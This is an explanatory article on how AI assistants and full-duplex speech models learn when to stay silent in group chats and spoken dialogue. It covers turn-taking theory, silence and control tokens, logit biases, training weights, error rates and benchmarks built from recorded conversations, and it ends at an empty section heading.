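# Learning when to stay silent in multi-party chat and full-duplex spoken dialogue

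## What it means for a model to decide not to speak

Most people use large language models as assistants in a two-party exchange, where the person writes something and the model replies. Developers now also place these models in group chats, meetings and devices with open microphones, where people talk mostly to one another. There a model must choose whether to say anything at all, which it rarely has to do in a two-party exchange. A *silence decision* is a model's choice, at one moment, to produce no message or speech although it could. A *decision point* is a moment at which the model must make this choice. Depending on the system, it may come with each new message, at a pause in the talk, or after a fixed slice of audio.

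Suppose three friends are planning a weekend away in a chat that includes an assistant. Ana asks Ben when his train arrives on Friday. The assistant could answer from the ticket Ben posted last week, but Ben answers her himself. Ben then asks the name of the restaurant with the tiled front from last year. The name is in the chat history, but Chloe remembers it, and she and Ben happily talk about the meal for a few messages. Chloe then suggests visiting the museum on Monday morning. None of the three knows that it is closed on Mondays, and they are about to book their trains home around the visit. The assistant could respond correctly to all three messages, but it should post only the correction about the museum, even though nobody asked for it.

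Ordinary assistant training contains no examples of choosing silence. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show a model many conversations, each ending in the reply the model should learn to reproduce. Later stages typically compare several replies to the same prompt and reward the better ones. Silence is not among the candidates, so the model gets no evidence about when it would have been right. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for teaching models when to join a group conversation, describes this as a hidden assumption: training for the best possible response presumes that some response is warranted. A language model also has to output something each time the surrounding software calls it, so a developer who wants silence must first define a symbol that means silence. Models that haven't been trained to decide when to speak mostly speak too often.

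### Turns, silences and the floor

People decide whether to stay silent many times a minute. The classic account of how they do it is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), which is based on tape recordings of natural talk. It describes a turn as made up of units such as a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can predict roughly where a unit will end while the speaker is still producing it. The point at which the unit could first count as complete is a *transition-relevance place*, where a change of speaker becomes possible. Until then the speaker holds the *floor*, one participant's temporary right to speak.

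The same ordered rules apply at each transition-relevance place. If the speaker has picked someone to go next, for instance by asking Ben a question, only Ben has the right and the obligation to speak. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If no one does, the speaker may carry on, and the rules apply again at the next such place. An assistant therefore has no right to the turn after Ana's question about the train. The turn-taking rules apply in the same way to the restaurant and the museum, since both come up when anyone may speak and nobody has to, but the two cases differ in how valuable a contribution would be.

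The rules also give silences different meanings. Sacks and colleagues call a silence inside a turn a pause, a silence after a possible completion a gap, and an extended silence in which nobody chooses to talk a lapse. Engineers tend to use "pause" for all of these. The others attribute the silence after Ana's question to Ben and hear it as a pause before his answer. One of the transcripts has lapses of 14 and 90 seconds between two people. The length of a silence is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone wants an assistant to fill it.

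A *backchannel* is a short listener signal, such as "mm-hm", that is neither silence nor a turn because it does not take the floor. Tests of speech models have to separate backchannels from interruptions, and length alone is not enough to tell them apart. *Duplex-MPE* (2026), a benchmark of spoken conversation among several parties, uses a judge to classify what models say when they should be silent. The judge accepted a 0.61-second "Got it." from one model but penalised a 0.48-second "Ask me." from another, because the shorter remark was an attempt to steer the conversation.

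### Half-duplex, full-duplex and the silence timer

*Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) puts the usual gap between human turns at 100 to 300 milliseconds, although producing an utterance takes 600 to 1500 milliseconds. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply before the other person has finished.

Most voice assistants have been *half-duplex*, meaning they can listen or speak but not both at once. A *full-duplex* system can do both at once. Half-duplex systems usually decide when to reply with a crude rule based on voice activity detection, a component that marks where speech starts and stops. If the silence after speech lasts long enough, the system treats the turn as over and replies. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 300 milliseconds as the threshold in older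 systems. *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, OpenAI's developer guide for its speech interface, uses 500 milliseconds in its example settings.

No timer setting suits every user. Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) point out in *A Survey of Recent Advances on Turn-taking Modeling in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that a long threshold makes the system sluggish, while a short one makes it cut in while the user is still thinking. They cite an average gap between turns of 200 milliseconds for humans, compared with 700 to 1000 milliseconds for spoken dialogue systems. *DuplexCascade* (2026), which presents a system without a timer-based detector, describes both failures in timer-based systems, which may interrupt a meaningful pause or stay silent when the user expects an immediate reply or a backchannel.

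Better detection helps with part of this. OpenAI also offers a "semantic" mode, in which a classifier estimates from the user's words whether the user has finished, and the system waits longer after an utterance that trails off. The classifier doesn't determine whether the user was talking to the machine or whether anyone wants a reply. With one user and one assistant, a finished utterance usually is meant for the assistant and calls for a reply, which is presumably why systems have relied on the timer for so long. With several people in the room, people often finish speaking without addressing the machine or wanting it to reply. Even identifying the *addressee*, the participant to whom someone directs an utterance, is no longer trivial in that setting, as Castillo-López and colleagues note.

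In text chat, an agent does not have to detect the end of a turn. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), a study of agents that play the social deduction game Werewolf, observes that a chat message is complete once someone posts it, so the agent only has to judge whether to contribute. This makes group chat a cleaner setting than speech for studying silence decisions. When a speech model interrupts, it may have misjudged the end of a sentence, or it may have judged the end correctly but should not have replied at all, and a recording will often not show which.

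Full-duplex speech is at the other extreme. Moshi, a speech model from the Kyutai laboratory, produces output for every 80-millisecond frame of audio, as Lu and colleagues describe. One minute of listening therefore contains 750 decision points, and a model that should stay quiet for the whole minute has to get every one right. If it wrongly started to speak in one frame out of a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt during more than half of such minutes. Real errors cluster, so the true figure would differ, but an error rate that looks negligible per frame can still make an assistant interrupt intolerably often.

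The label "full-duplex" reveals little about how a system behaves, and a model that can listen while it speaks must still learn when to stay silent. Chen and Yu (2025), in *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue*, reserve "true" full-duplex for systems that listen and speak at the same time, and call those that switch quickly between the two pseudo-full-duplex. Lu and colleagues found that several open systems released after OpenAI's GPT-4o demonstration of May 2024 worked largely in a half-duplex way. Users could interrupt these systems, but they handled only one stream at a time. Lu and colleagues also argue that two systems with almost the same architecture can handle backchannels differently because of differences in their training data.

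### Silence and abstention

Researchers separately study *abstention*, where a model declines to answer because it is unsure, lacks evidence, or risks making something up. Nama and colleagues point out that abstention depends on what the model knows, whereas silence in a group also depends on the interaction. An agent with a useful answer may still do well to say nothing, because speaking would break the flow or duplicate another participant's role.

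Abstaining from an answer and staying silent can each occur without the other. The assistant in the friends' chat could be certain of Ben's arrival time and the restaurant's name, and it should still post neither. But if Ana had asked the assistant by name for Saturday's weather and it had no forecast, it should abstain by replying "I don't know", because she would have selected it as next speaker and would be waiting. Silence would leave her wondering whether the assistant had seen the question.

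A model's confidence in its answer cannot be used to estimate the chance that the group wants to hear it. A developer could perfect the model's confidence estimates without making it any better at predicting whether the group wants an answer. A model that spoke whenever it was sure of its facts would speak more often as it learned more, and so become more of a nuisance.

### Counting the two errors

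Nama and colleagues measure two kinds of error separately. The *false interruption rate* is the share of moments requiring silence in which the model speaks. The *missed intervention rate* is the share of moments requiring speech in which it stays silent. In the friends' chat, an assistant that answered all three messages would have a false interruption rate of 100% (two out of two) and a missed intervention rate of zero. An assistant that never posted would have a false interruption rate of zero and a missed intervention rate of 100% (one out of one).

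Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this. The silent assistant is right about two messages out of three, and longer conversations make the effect worse because silence is correct at most moments in a group. In the *When2Speak* test set, silence is correct at 87% of the decision points, so a program that never spoke would score 87%.

*Balanced accuracy* corrects for the imbalance by averaging accuracy on "speak" cases and accuracy on "silent" cases. It equals one minus the average of the two error rates. The table applies the measures to three policies on data with that 87% share of silence.

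| Policy | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0% | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| Always speaks | 100% | 0% | 13% | 50% |
| Errs one time in five on each kind of case | 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The mute program has higher plain accuracy than a model that gets four out of five cases of each kind right. One of the models that Nama and colleagues trained has error rates of 22.7% and 18.6%, close to the bottom row, while two of their smallest models match the top row because they learned to stay silent at every decision point. This training failure is called *collapse to silence*, and anyone who tracked only plain accuracy could mistake it for success. Their main score is Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and permanent silence scores about 0.47 on this test set.

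Balanced accuracy still combines two error rates into one number. A model with error rates of 5% and 45% scores the same 75% as a model with 45% and 5%, but the two would behave very differently in conversation, which is a reason to report both rates.

### When speaking is worth the interruption

Which of those two models a group would prefer depends on how much each error costs. Let C_I be the cost of a wrong interruption and C_M the cost of a missed contribution, and let p be the probability, at a given decision point, that the group wants the assistant to speak. If the assistant speaks, it errs with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_I. If it stays silent, it errs with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_M. Speaking is the cheaper choice when

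(1 − p) × C_I < p × C_M,

and moving the terms in p to one side gives

p > C_I / (C_I + C_M).

If an interruption and a missed contribution are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so the assistant should speak whenever the group is more likely than not to want it to. If an interruption is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75. Reading an unnecessary line about opening hours takes the friends a few seconds, but without that line they could lose the chance to visit. If the missed contribution is nine times as bad, the assistant should speak at any probability above 0.1. Staying silent about the restaurant does almost no harm, since Chloe remembers the name, so the threshold rises towards 1. The harm from each error depends on the message and the moment, so a single fixed level of talkativeness is a compromise at best.

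Accuracy scores set a relative weight for missed contributions and false interruptions, even if nobody chose it. Plain accuracy weights all errors equally, which implies a threshold of 0.5 for speaking. Balanced accuracy gives each case in the rarer class more weight. If 13% of decision points call for speech, one missed contribution counts as much as nearly seven false interruptions, and a threshold of 0.13 maximises the score. An assistant tuned for balanced accuracy on such data would therefore speak rather often.

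This reasoning predates language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed that software should act unasked only when the expected value of acting exceeds that of doing nothing. He assigned a utility to each of four outcomes (the program acts or does not, and the user has a given goal or does not) and solved for the probability of the goal at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility. The formula with C_I and C_M is a special case, where C_I is the utility lost by acting when the user doesn't want help, and C_M is the utility lost by not acting when the user does.

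His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had opened in Microsoft Outlook, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, and compared it with such thresholds. The thresholds could rise when the user was deep in another task, because an unwanted action would be more disruptive, and fall when the user was in a hurry, because missing help would do more harm. At intermediate probabilities, LookOut could also ask the user before acting. Asking works less well in a group chat, because "Would you like me to look that up?" is itself a message that everyone has to read.

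Horvitz also treated waiting as a third option, which transfers much better to conversation. He held that a program should consider deferring its action to a time when it will distract the user less. LookOut held back while the user read, and waited longer for longer messages. When a model can wait, staying silent now forfeits the contribution only if no later opening comes. If a later moment would serve equally well with probability r, the expected loss from staying silent now falls to (1 − r) × C_M. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and there is an even chance of a later opening, the threshold for speaking rises from 0.5 to about 0.67.

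Waiting to speak is riskier in a group than in a conversation between two people. Sacks and colleagues observe that when two people talk, a listener who passes up an optional opening is sure to get a turn eventually. With three or more, a listener has no such guarantee, because another listener may start or the speaker may pick someone else, so anyone who wants to speak is under pressure to take the first opening. A chat participant who waits can still post at any time, but the subject may have changed by then. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with hotel prices in a group chat about a trip. The prices are a distraction before the group starts discussing accommodation and useless once it has chosen a hotel. The researchers also examined the reasoning that language models produced when they decided to speak. In 92.8% of the justifications,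 the only argument was that the contribution was relevant to the current turn, while 0.14% included an explicit comparison with waiting for a later moment.

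## How silence is represented in a model's output

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and the surrounding software converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. An ordinary vocabulary has no token for saying nothing, so developers either leave the model idle until another component calls it or add symbols that produce no message or sound. Their choice affects how often the model decides whether to stay silent and how easily someone can make it quieter later. It also determines whether a backchannel can be anything other than a very short turn. Most of the evidence here comes from developers' descriptions of their own systems, which show what a design makes possible but not whether it behaves well.

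### A gate outside the model

In the simplest arrangement, a separate component follows the conversation and calls the language model when a reply seems due, so silence is the absence of a call. The silence timer in half-duplex assistants works this way, as do the detectors in the speech systems Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5. *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes both systems as "system-level" full-duplex, because an external voice activity detector manages the turns of an otherwise half-duplex model. In a group chat, the component can be a small text classifier that reads each new message. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that took 5.9 milliseconds per turn, compared with 30.1 for a language model with 8 billion parameters that made the decision itself.

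A classifier used as a gate is also easy to adjust. It outputs the probability that a reply is due, and a developer can set any threshold on that probability, including the cost-based one, C_I / (C_I + C_M), without changing the language model.

The gate's weakness is that it has less information than the model behind it. Fang, Guo and Feng (2026) argue in *BayLing-Duplex* that handing turn-taking to a small front-end module limits the whole system, since an acoustic detector has no access to meaning. In the friends' chat, a gate would need the information that the museum closes on Mondays to recognise Chloe's suggestion as a moment to speak, but that information is in the model, which the gate has not yet called. The model can correct a false alarm if it has its own way of staying silent, but it cannot recover a moment that the gate misses, because it is never called.

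Some gates use the content of the user's speech. *SoulX-Duplug* (2026) describes a plug-in module that transcribes the speech as it arrives and labels each chunk of audio with one of five states: no content, content, a backchannel, a complete utterance, or a pause in an incomplete one. The last label lets the assistant wait through a pause that a timer-based system might treat as the end of the turn. The backchannel label marks the *user's* "mm-hm", so the assistant can keep talking through it. This label doesn't enable the assistant to produce backchannels itself, and a system may have either ability without the other.

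*DuplexCascade* falls between a gate and a model that decides for itself. It replaces the detector with a timer. About every 0.6 seconds, the software sends the latest piece of the transcript to the language model. The model then decides whether to speak, and can answer with words or with a special token that controls the flow of the conversation.

### A silence token in the vocabulary

A developer can leave the decision to speak entirely to the language model by adding one token that means "I say nothing now" and training the model to produce it wherever silence is right. In the group-chat version that Patel and colleagues built, the model reads the conversation after each turn and generates one token, using what it has learned about museums to choose between silence and a reply. If it generates the silence token, generation stops. Any other token becomes the beginning of a reply.

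The silence token competes separately with each word that could open a reply, so whether the model speaks can depend on how the software picks a token. Suppose the model gives silence a probability of 0.30 and spreads the other 0.70 over many possible openings, the most likely of which gets 0.12. Under *greedy decoding*, where the software always takes the most probable token, the model stays silent even though the total probability of a reply is 0.70. If the software instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, the model speaks 70% of the time. Neither rule matches the cost argument, which compares the total probability of speaking with a threshold. A developer can make that comparison by subtracting the silence token's probability from 1 and using the result, here 0.70, as the model's estimate of p.

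The same adjustment can take the form of a *logit bias*, a constant b that the software adds to the silence token's logit before it computes the probabilities. Write z_s for the logit of the silence token and z_v for the logit of any other token v. The odds of silence against speech are

e^(z_s) / (sum of e^(z_v) over all other tokens v),

and adding b to z_s multiplies these odds by e^b. If the software then lets the model speak whenever speech is more probable than silence, the effective threshold on p becomes e^b / (1 + e^b). Setting b = ln(C_I / C_M) makes this equal to C_I / (C_I + C_M). When an interruption is three times as bad as a missed contribution, the right bias is ln 3, about 1.1. When a missed contribution is nine times as bad as an interruption, it is about −2.2. Nobody has to retrain anything. But the bias only trades one kind of error for the other, and a model that cannot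 tell the museum from the restaurant will not learn to do so because someone turned a dial.

A single silence token doesn't distinguish backchannels from longer replies. A model with this vocabulary generates "mm-hm" as an ordinary reply that ends early, and its first token comes from the same set as the first token of a long reply. Biasing the silence token therefore makes backchannels and longer replies both rarer or both more common.

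### Speak or stay silent first, then find the words

Other designs have the model choose between two symbols before it writes any text, which separates the decision to speak from the wording. *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Models* (2024) puts the language model in one of two states, speaking or listening. Each state has its own two control tokens, one for staying in that state and one for switching to the other. While listening, the model either waits for more input or starts to speak. It may start because the user has finished or because an interruption seems appropriate.

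In *AdaptDuplex* (2026), the model processes time windows of varying length and begins its output for each one with a control token for listening or speaking. Commands for memory and for starting or cancelling numbered operations may come next, followed by any text. The developers point out that, because the decision is an explicit token, a logit bias can change the system's behaviour at runtime without changing the weights. The formula for b still applies unchanged. Greedy decoding also stops being a problem because there are only two candidates, so it correctly chooses speaking with a probability of 0.70 over silence with 0.30.

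A two-way choice between silence and speech does not require new symbols. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups an existing speech model's padding tokens as silence and all its other tokens as speech. Backchannels still count as speech, and the researchers leave a separate class for them to future work.

In all these designs, the model decides whether to speak before it generates what it would say. This matters little when someone has asked it a question. But the value of an unprompted remark depends on its content, so the model has to judge a remark that is represented only in its internal activations, if at all.

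### Padding in Moshi's parallel streams

Chat messages and windows of speech give a model natural points to decide whether to speak. Moshi has no such points because it doesn't divide dialogue into speaker turns (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). It listens continuously while generating a constant stream of audio, some of which is silence.

Moshi converts audio into tokens and back with a *codec* named Mimi. Mimi splits the audio into Moshi's 80-millisecond frames, 12.5 per second, and represents each frame with eight tokens, each from a list of 2,048 entries. One token mainly captures what the speaker is saying, and the other seven capture how it sounds. At every step, Moshi handles 17 parallel streams of tokens: eight for the user's audio, eight for its own audio, and one for the text of its own speech, which Défossez and colleagues call the Inner Monologue.

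Even a single voice takes 100 audio tokens per second, too many for a large model to generate one after another in real time. Moshi therefore splits the work between two networks. The large one, which the developers built from a text model with 7 billion parameters, runs once per step, or 12.5 times per second of audio (Kyutai, 2024), and condenses the conversation so far into a list of numbers. A much smaller network uses that summary to generate the tokens for the current step, starting with the text. The model also learns to predict the user's tokens, but in live use the software replaces those predictions with the microphone audio. Moshi can therefore talk while the user talks, and it receives the user's audio whether or not it is talking.

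Moshi represents silence with padding tokens in its text stream and with tokens that decode into a nearly silent waveform in its audio streams, where silence has no fixed code. Padding also fills most of the text stream while Moshi is talking, because English speech takes only three or four text tokens per second and the stream has 12.5 places per second. Défossez and colleagues found that padding makes up about 65% of the text tokens in conversational English. A padding token means only that no new text belongs to that frame, so it can appear in the middle of a long word as well as during a minute of listening.

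The start of speech is easier to locate. The text stream normally contains an end-of-padding token before a word, so the model first predicts that a word is coming and then predicts which word. When the software forces this token during a silence, Moshi starts talking at once, so a bias on the token should make Moshi more or less likely to speak. But the same token also comes before words in mid-sentence, so a constant bias would probably disturb the rhythm of Moshi's speech too, unless the software applied it only after a long run of padding. The token also doesn't indicate how long Moshi will speak, because it comes before a backchannel such as "mm-hm" just as it comes before a five-minute story. Moshi has no separate token for stopping and falls silent when no further word follows in the text stream.

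Later systems with the same 12.5 steps per second mark whole turns instead of words. In *CharDuplex* (2026), the model emits padding while it listens, then a start token and the text of its reply, then more padding until the audio has caught up with the text, and finally an end token. If the user interrupts, the model emits the end token early and stops speaking. Padding alone is still ambiguous, but the most recent start or end token shows whether the model is speaking or listening. Since a start token occurs once per turn, biasing it would change how readily the model takes a turn without affecting the spacing of words. *SALM-Duplex* (2025) also aligns text and speech by turns, and found no improvement from Moshi's word-by-word alignment.

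*The Silent Thought* (2026) raises a different objection to filling the listening time with one repeated symbol. The model computes at every step of the user's speech but produces nothing useful, and the monotonous output may even degrade its performance. The paper proposes letting the model reason internally during those steps. This is a reasonable use of them, since a model may listen for most of an hour.

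### Dedicated control tokens and heads

Several systems from 2026 go a small step beyond Moshi's padding and use tokens that each have a single meaning. Fang and colleagues converted GLM-4-Voice, a turn-based speech model, into the full-duplex BayLing-Duplex by adding four tokens to its vocabulary. These stand for silence, the start of a reply, text that is complete while its audio is still playing, and the end of both text and audio. The model works in 0.8-second blocks, each containing ten tokens of user speech, five places for text or control tokens, and ten tokens of the assistant's speech. Timing decisions become ordinary next-token predictions, so the model needs no extra classifier.

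The block length is a compromise between stable turn-taking and delay. A much shorter block would have too few text positions to hold even a piece of a word, which Fang and colleagues associate with jittery turn-taking. A longer block adds delay. With 0.8-second blocks, the model cannot reply sooner than 0.8 seconds after the user finishes, much later than people usually do. When a user interrupts in the middle of a block, the model first completes the speech tokens it has begun. The developers did not explore backchannels, and none of their four tokens is for them.

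KRAFTON's *Raon-Speech Technical Report* (2026) goes furthest in separating the meanings that Moshi's padding combines. In its full-duplex model, Raon-SpeechChat, a silence token means that the assistant is listening, and padding means only that the audio of a word is still playing. A begin-word token comes before each piece of the assistant's text. While listening, the model either repeats the silence token or emits a token that starts speech. It returns to listening when it next predicts the silence token.

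Raon-SpeechChat also has a separate token that replaces the begin-word token at the start of its own backchannels. An operator can therefore make backchannels rarer or switch them off without making the assistant slower to answer questions, which none of the designs described so far allows. People may find a meeting assistant irritating because of its murmurs of agreement or because of its longer turns, and this token lets the operator adjust the two separately.

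Lychee-FD, built by Liu and colleagues, separates the decision to speak from the text stream. A shared stack of 24 layers processes the input and feeds three *heads*, smaller stacks of layers that run in parallel and produce text, speech and control signals respectively. The control head runs at 25 steps per second and marks the beginning of the assistant's speech with a start token and the end with a stop token. Because a different head produces the words, a developer could in principle bias the start token without affecting word choice.

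Liu and colleagues made the split because text and speech conflict during training, which has little to do with silence. In a model that shares all its layers, they measured the directions in which training on text and training on speech would push the weights of each layer. The directions agreed in the early layers and conflicted in the deep ones. They found the same pattern in Moshi. Without separate heads, the accuracy of Lychee-FD's spoken answers to factual questions fell from 46.2% to 27.6%. This is good evidence that text and speech benefit from separate layers, but not that timing benefits from its own head.

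A model with a cleanly designed control head can still handle conversation poorly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Lychee-FD stops talking whenever the user says anything, and that it still has difficulty telling an instruction from a remark to someone else in the room. They attribute this to training data made up mostly of two-party dialogues. They may well be right, since the model learns when to produce a stop token from those examples. In an independent test, *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) paired Lychee-FD with other full-duplex models and with a copy of itself. The recordings contained a lot of garbled audio, especially when it talked to its copy.

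In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe that these three systems define their controls at different levels of detail and have no common set of actions. Their own list of actions separates *wait*, which means staying silent because the user has not finished, from *ignore*, which means staying silent because the speech is irrelevant to the assistant. The silence tokens of BayLing-Duplex and Raon-SpeechChat do not express this distinction. Suppose a man dictating a shopping list pauses to think, calls "No more biscuits!" to a child in the next room, and then carries on with the list. The assistant should be silent throughout, and with those tokens its output would be identical during the pause and the shout. The difference would show only when it reads the list back, which should include whatever followed the pause but not mention biscuits. A model can still track the distinction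 internally, but a developer who watches only the tokens cannot see whether it has.

### The weight of silence in training

In all designs where the model itself predicts silence, silence tokens vastly outnumber start tokens in the training data, because a turn has one beginning and a listener can stay silent for minutes. Training adds up the model's prediction errors over all tokens, so the common token dominates the sum. Developers respond by giving tokens different weights. Défossez and colleagues halved the weight of padding during Moshi's pre-training on audio. KRAFTON weighted padding at 0.75 and silence at 0.5, lowered silence to 0.25 during fine-tuning, and multiplied the weight of the rare backchannel token by 50. Having separate tokens for silence and padding helps here too, since a developer cannot reduce the weight of Moshi's silences without also reducing the weight of the padding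 inside its words.

BayLing-Duplex shows how much the weights matter. Fang and colleagues played 199 spoken instructions to versions of the model and counted how often each one began replying within three seconds.

| Weight of the silence token | Weight of the start and end tokens | Replies within three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 73.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 82.4% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88.9% |

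The version with equal weights still answered six in ten instructions within three seconds, which suggests it was slow or erratic. Its developers describe it as collapsed into near-permanent silence, which seems too strong, though the direction of the effect is clear. The experiment did not measure how often the model spoke when it should have stayed silent. All 199 instructions called for a reply, so a version that also spoke at random moments would have scored almost as well.

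The next stage of training, which used Direct Preference Optimization, had a similar slant. This method shows the model pairs of examples and trains it to favour the better one. In the worse examples, the assistant either began its reply two to five seconds late or kept talking for three to five seconds after an interruption. No pair included an example of the assistant replying when nobody wanted a reply. Prompt replies rose to 92.0%, and the model stopped within two seconds after 100% of interruptions, up from 91.4%. Its false interruption rate could have risen or fallen.

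Training weights also change the meaning of a model's probabilities. If token k has true probability p_k at some moment in the training data, and errors on it carry the weight w_k, a model that minimises the weighted error perfectly will output a probability proportional to w_k × p_k. With a weight of 10 on the start token and 0.1 on silence, the odds of starting come out 100 times too high. If a reply begins at one in a hundred comparable moments in the data, the ideal model assigns starting a probability of about 50%. The weights therefore have the same effect as a logit bias. A developer who wants to use the threshold C_I / (C_I + C_M) should first remove this bias by subtracting ln 100, about 4.6, from the start token's logit. Real models only approximate the ideal, so the correction would need checking against held-out conversations.

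### From errors per step to errors per hour

The designs differ most in how many chances a model has to be wrong. At 80 milliseconds a step, an hour of audio contains 45,000 decisions. If an assistant should stay silent for the whole hour but wrongly starts to speak at one step in 10,000, it will produce 4.5 unwanted utterances on average. With 0.4-second steps, the hour contains 9,000 decisions, and the same error rate produces 0.9 unwanted utterances. The table applies this calculation, which treats the steps as independent, to the systems above.

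| System | Length of a step | Decisions per hour | Unwanted utterances per hour at 1 error in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lychee-FD | 40 milliseconds | 90,000 | 9 |
| Moshi, Raon-SpeechChat | 80 milliseconds | 45,000 | 4.5 |
| Hypothetical system | 0.4 seconds | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| DuplexCascade | 0.6 seconds | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| BayLing-Duplex | 0.8 seconds | 4,500 | 0.45 |

The table does not rank the systems, because their error rates per step may differ. A cough or a voice on the radio lasts equally long whatever the step length, so one cough may risk a false start in ten consecutive steps of Lychee-FD but in only one block of BayLing-Duplex. The number of decisions also depends partly on how they are counted. Each BayLing-Duplex block has five places where a start token could appear, and counting those gives 22,500 chances per hour instead of 4,500. Unwanted utterances per hour of real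 audio would be a fairer basis for comparison.

Rates from group chat are on yet another scale. One model that Nama and colleagues trained had a false interruption rate of 22.7%. If 87% of the messages in a 200-message conversation call for silence, an assistant with that rate would post about 40 unwanted messages.

How the software picks tokens matters more as the steps get shorter. If a model gives starting to speak a 1% chance in every frame of a two-second pause, greedy decoding keeps it silent. Random sampling picks a token in each of the 25 frames, so the model has a 22% chance of starting during the pause. Fang and colleagues sampled with a *temperature* of 0.8, which makes improbable tokens even less likely. If silence and starting were the only options, this would reduce the 1% chance per frame to about 0.3%.

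A false start is heard immediately and can't be undone, while a model that wrongly stays silent for one frame loses 80 milliseconds before it can try again. At this scale, a missed intervention therefore mostly causes delay. Suppose a model has a 0.1 probability of starting in each frame once the user wants an answer, so that it starts after ten frames on average, or 0.8 seconds. A bias that halves the odds of starting cuts the 4.5 false starts per hour to about 2.25 and raises the average delay to 19 frames, or 1.5 seconds.

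## Tests built from recorded human conversations

Researchers can use recordings of people talking to test whether a model knows when to stay silent. They stop a transcript after some utterance, pick a participant who was not talking, and ask the model whether that participant should speak now. The right answer is "speak" if the participant produced the next utterance and "silent" if someone else did. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so a hundred hours of meetings yield thousands of labelled decision points. However, the labels record what people did, and it is much harder to establish that an assistant should have done the same.

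### From addressees to the ends of turns

The earliest of these tests, from *Addressee and Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversation* (Ouchi and Tsuboi, 2016), did not give models the option of staying silent. A model read a conversation from chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system, then chose whom to answer and which of several candidate replies to send. Users of these rooms tend to begin a message with the name of the person they are answering, so the researchers took the addressee from the first word. Their best model picked the right addressee in 68.5% of cases, compared with 55.6% for a rule that always picked the most recent other speaker. Accuracy fell from 88% with up to five participants to 62% with more than a hundred.

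Every case in this dataset is a message that somebody sent to a named person, and the model is told in advance that it is the one replying, so the dataset doesn't test whether it should reply. Ouchi and Tsuboi acknowledged this and called predicting whether to respond at all an important next challenge. Later work chose addressees more accurately, and the survey *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (2025) lists an accuracy of 84.65% on another collection of Ubuntu chat. But *Do LLMs suffer from Multi-Party Hangover?* (2024), which tests language models on the same two choices, still tells them who speaks next.

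Speech researchers started by predicting when a turn ends. In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on dialogues in which a special token marks each change of speaker. After every word, the model uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the other person speaks next. In one example, it gave a low probability after "yesterday" at the start of a story and a high one after "tomorrow" in answer to a question about when two people would meet. Its balanced accuracy was 82% on spontaneous speech and 91% on dialogues with assistants. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on the test data.

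They also pointed out that a transcript shows only the changes of speaker that happened, and doesn't mark the transition-relevance places where someone could have started speaking but didn't. Their solution was to rely on frequency. If a kind of place suits a change of speaker, people will often take the turn there across a large corpus, and the model can learn how often. This works well for estimating how often people use an opening, but it can't determine whether speaking at one particular opening would have been welcome.

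In *Voice Activity Projection*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) applied the same idea to sound. Their model forecasts which of two speakers will be audible over the next two seconds. It divides that time into four intervals of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. Each speaker is either active or silent in each interval, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each one. To forecast a backchannel, they add up the probabilities of the patterns in which the listener makes a brief sound and the current speaker keeps talking. To forecast a change of speaker, they compare the patterns in which only the current speaker is talking at the end of the window with those in which only the other speaker is.

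The method needs no hand-labeled audio, which helps explain why it has lasted. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* extends it to three speakers, and *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) still uses the 256 patterns. In the original results, changes of speaker were rarer than continuations and hard to predict. When both people fell silent, a program that always predicted that the same speaker would continue had a weighted F1 score of 0.843 (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of events found). The model reached 0.899, but its F1 on changes of speaker alone was only 0.51.

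Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024), in *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, used an experiment to identify the unused openings. They played 55 long turns from unscripted conversations to 118 native English speakers, who made a short sound such as "hmm" wherever they felt they could respond. A gap between two words counted as an opening if the proportion of responses there exceeded 0.3. The researchers then asked seven language models whether each gap was an opening, giving them only the words up to that point. GPT-4 Omni did best, with an F1 of about 0.15. It found roughly one opening in six, and about six in seven of its predictions were wrong. The smallest model found 92% of the openings by predicting one at almost every gap.

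These models date from 2024 and had no access to intonation, and a prediction one word off counted as a miss. The listener results are less dated. About 59 people heard each turn and together produced 159 responses on average, so a typical listener found 2.7 places to respond in half a minute of talk. The other person in the original conversation hadn't taken the floor at any of those points. A murmur needs less of an opening than a full turn does, but a test built from the transcript alone would label all these moments "silent".

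### Three characters and a silence token

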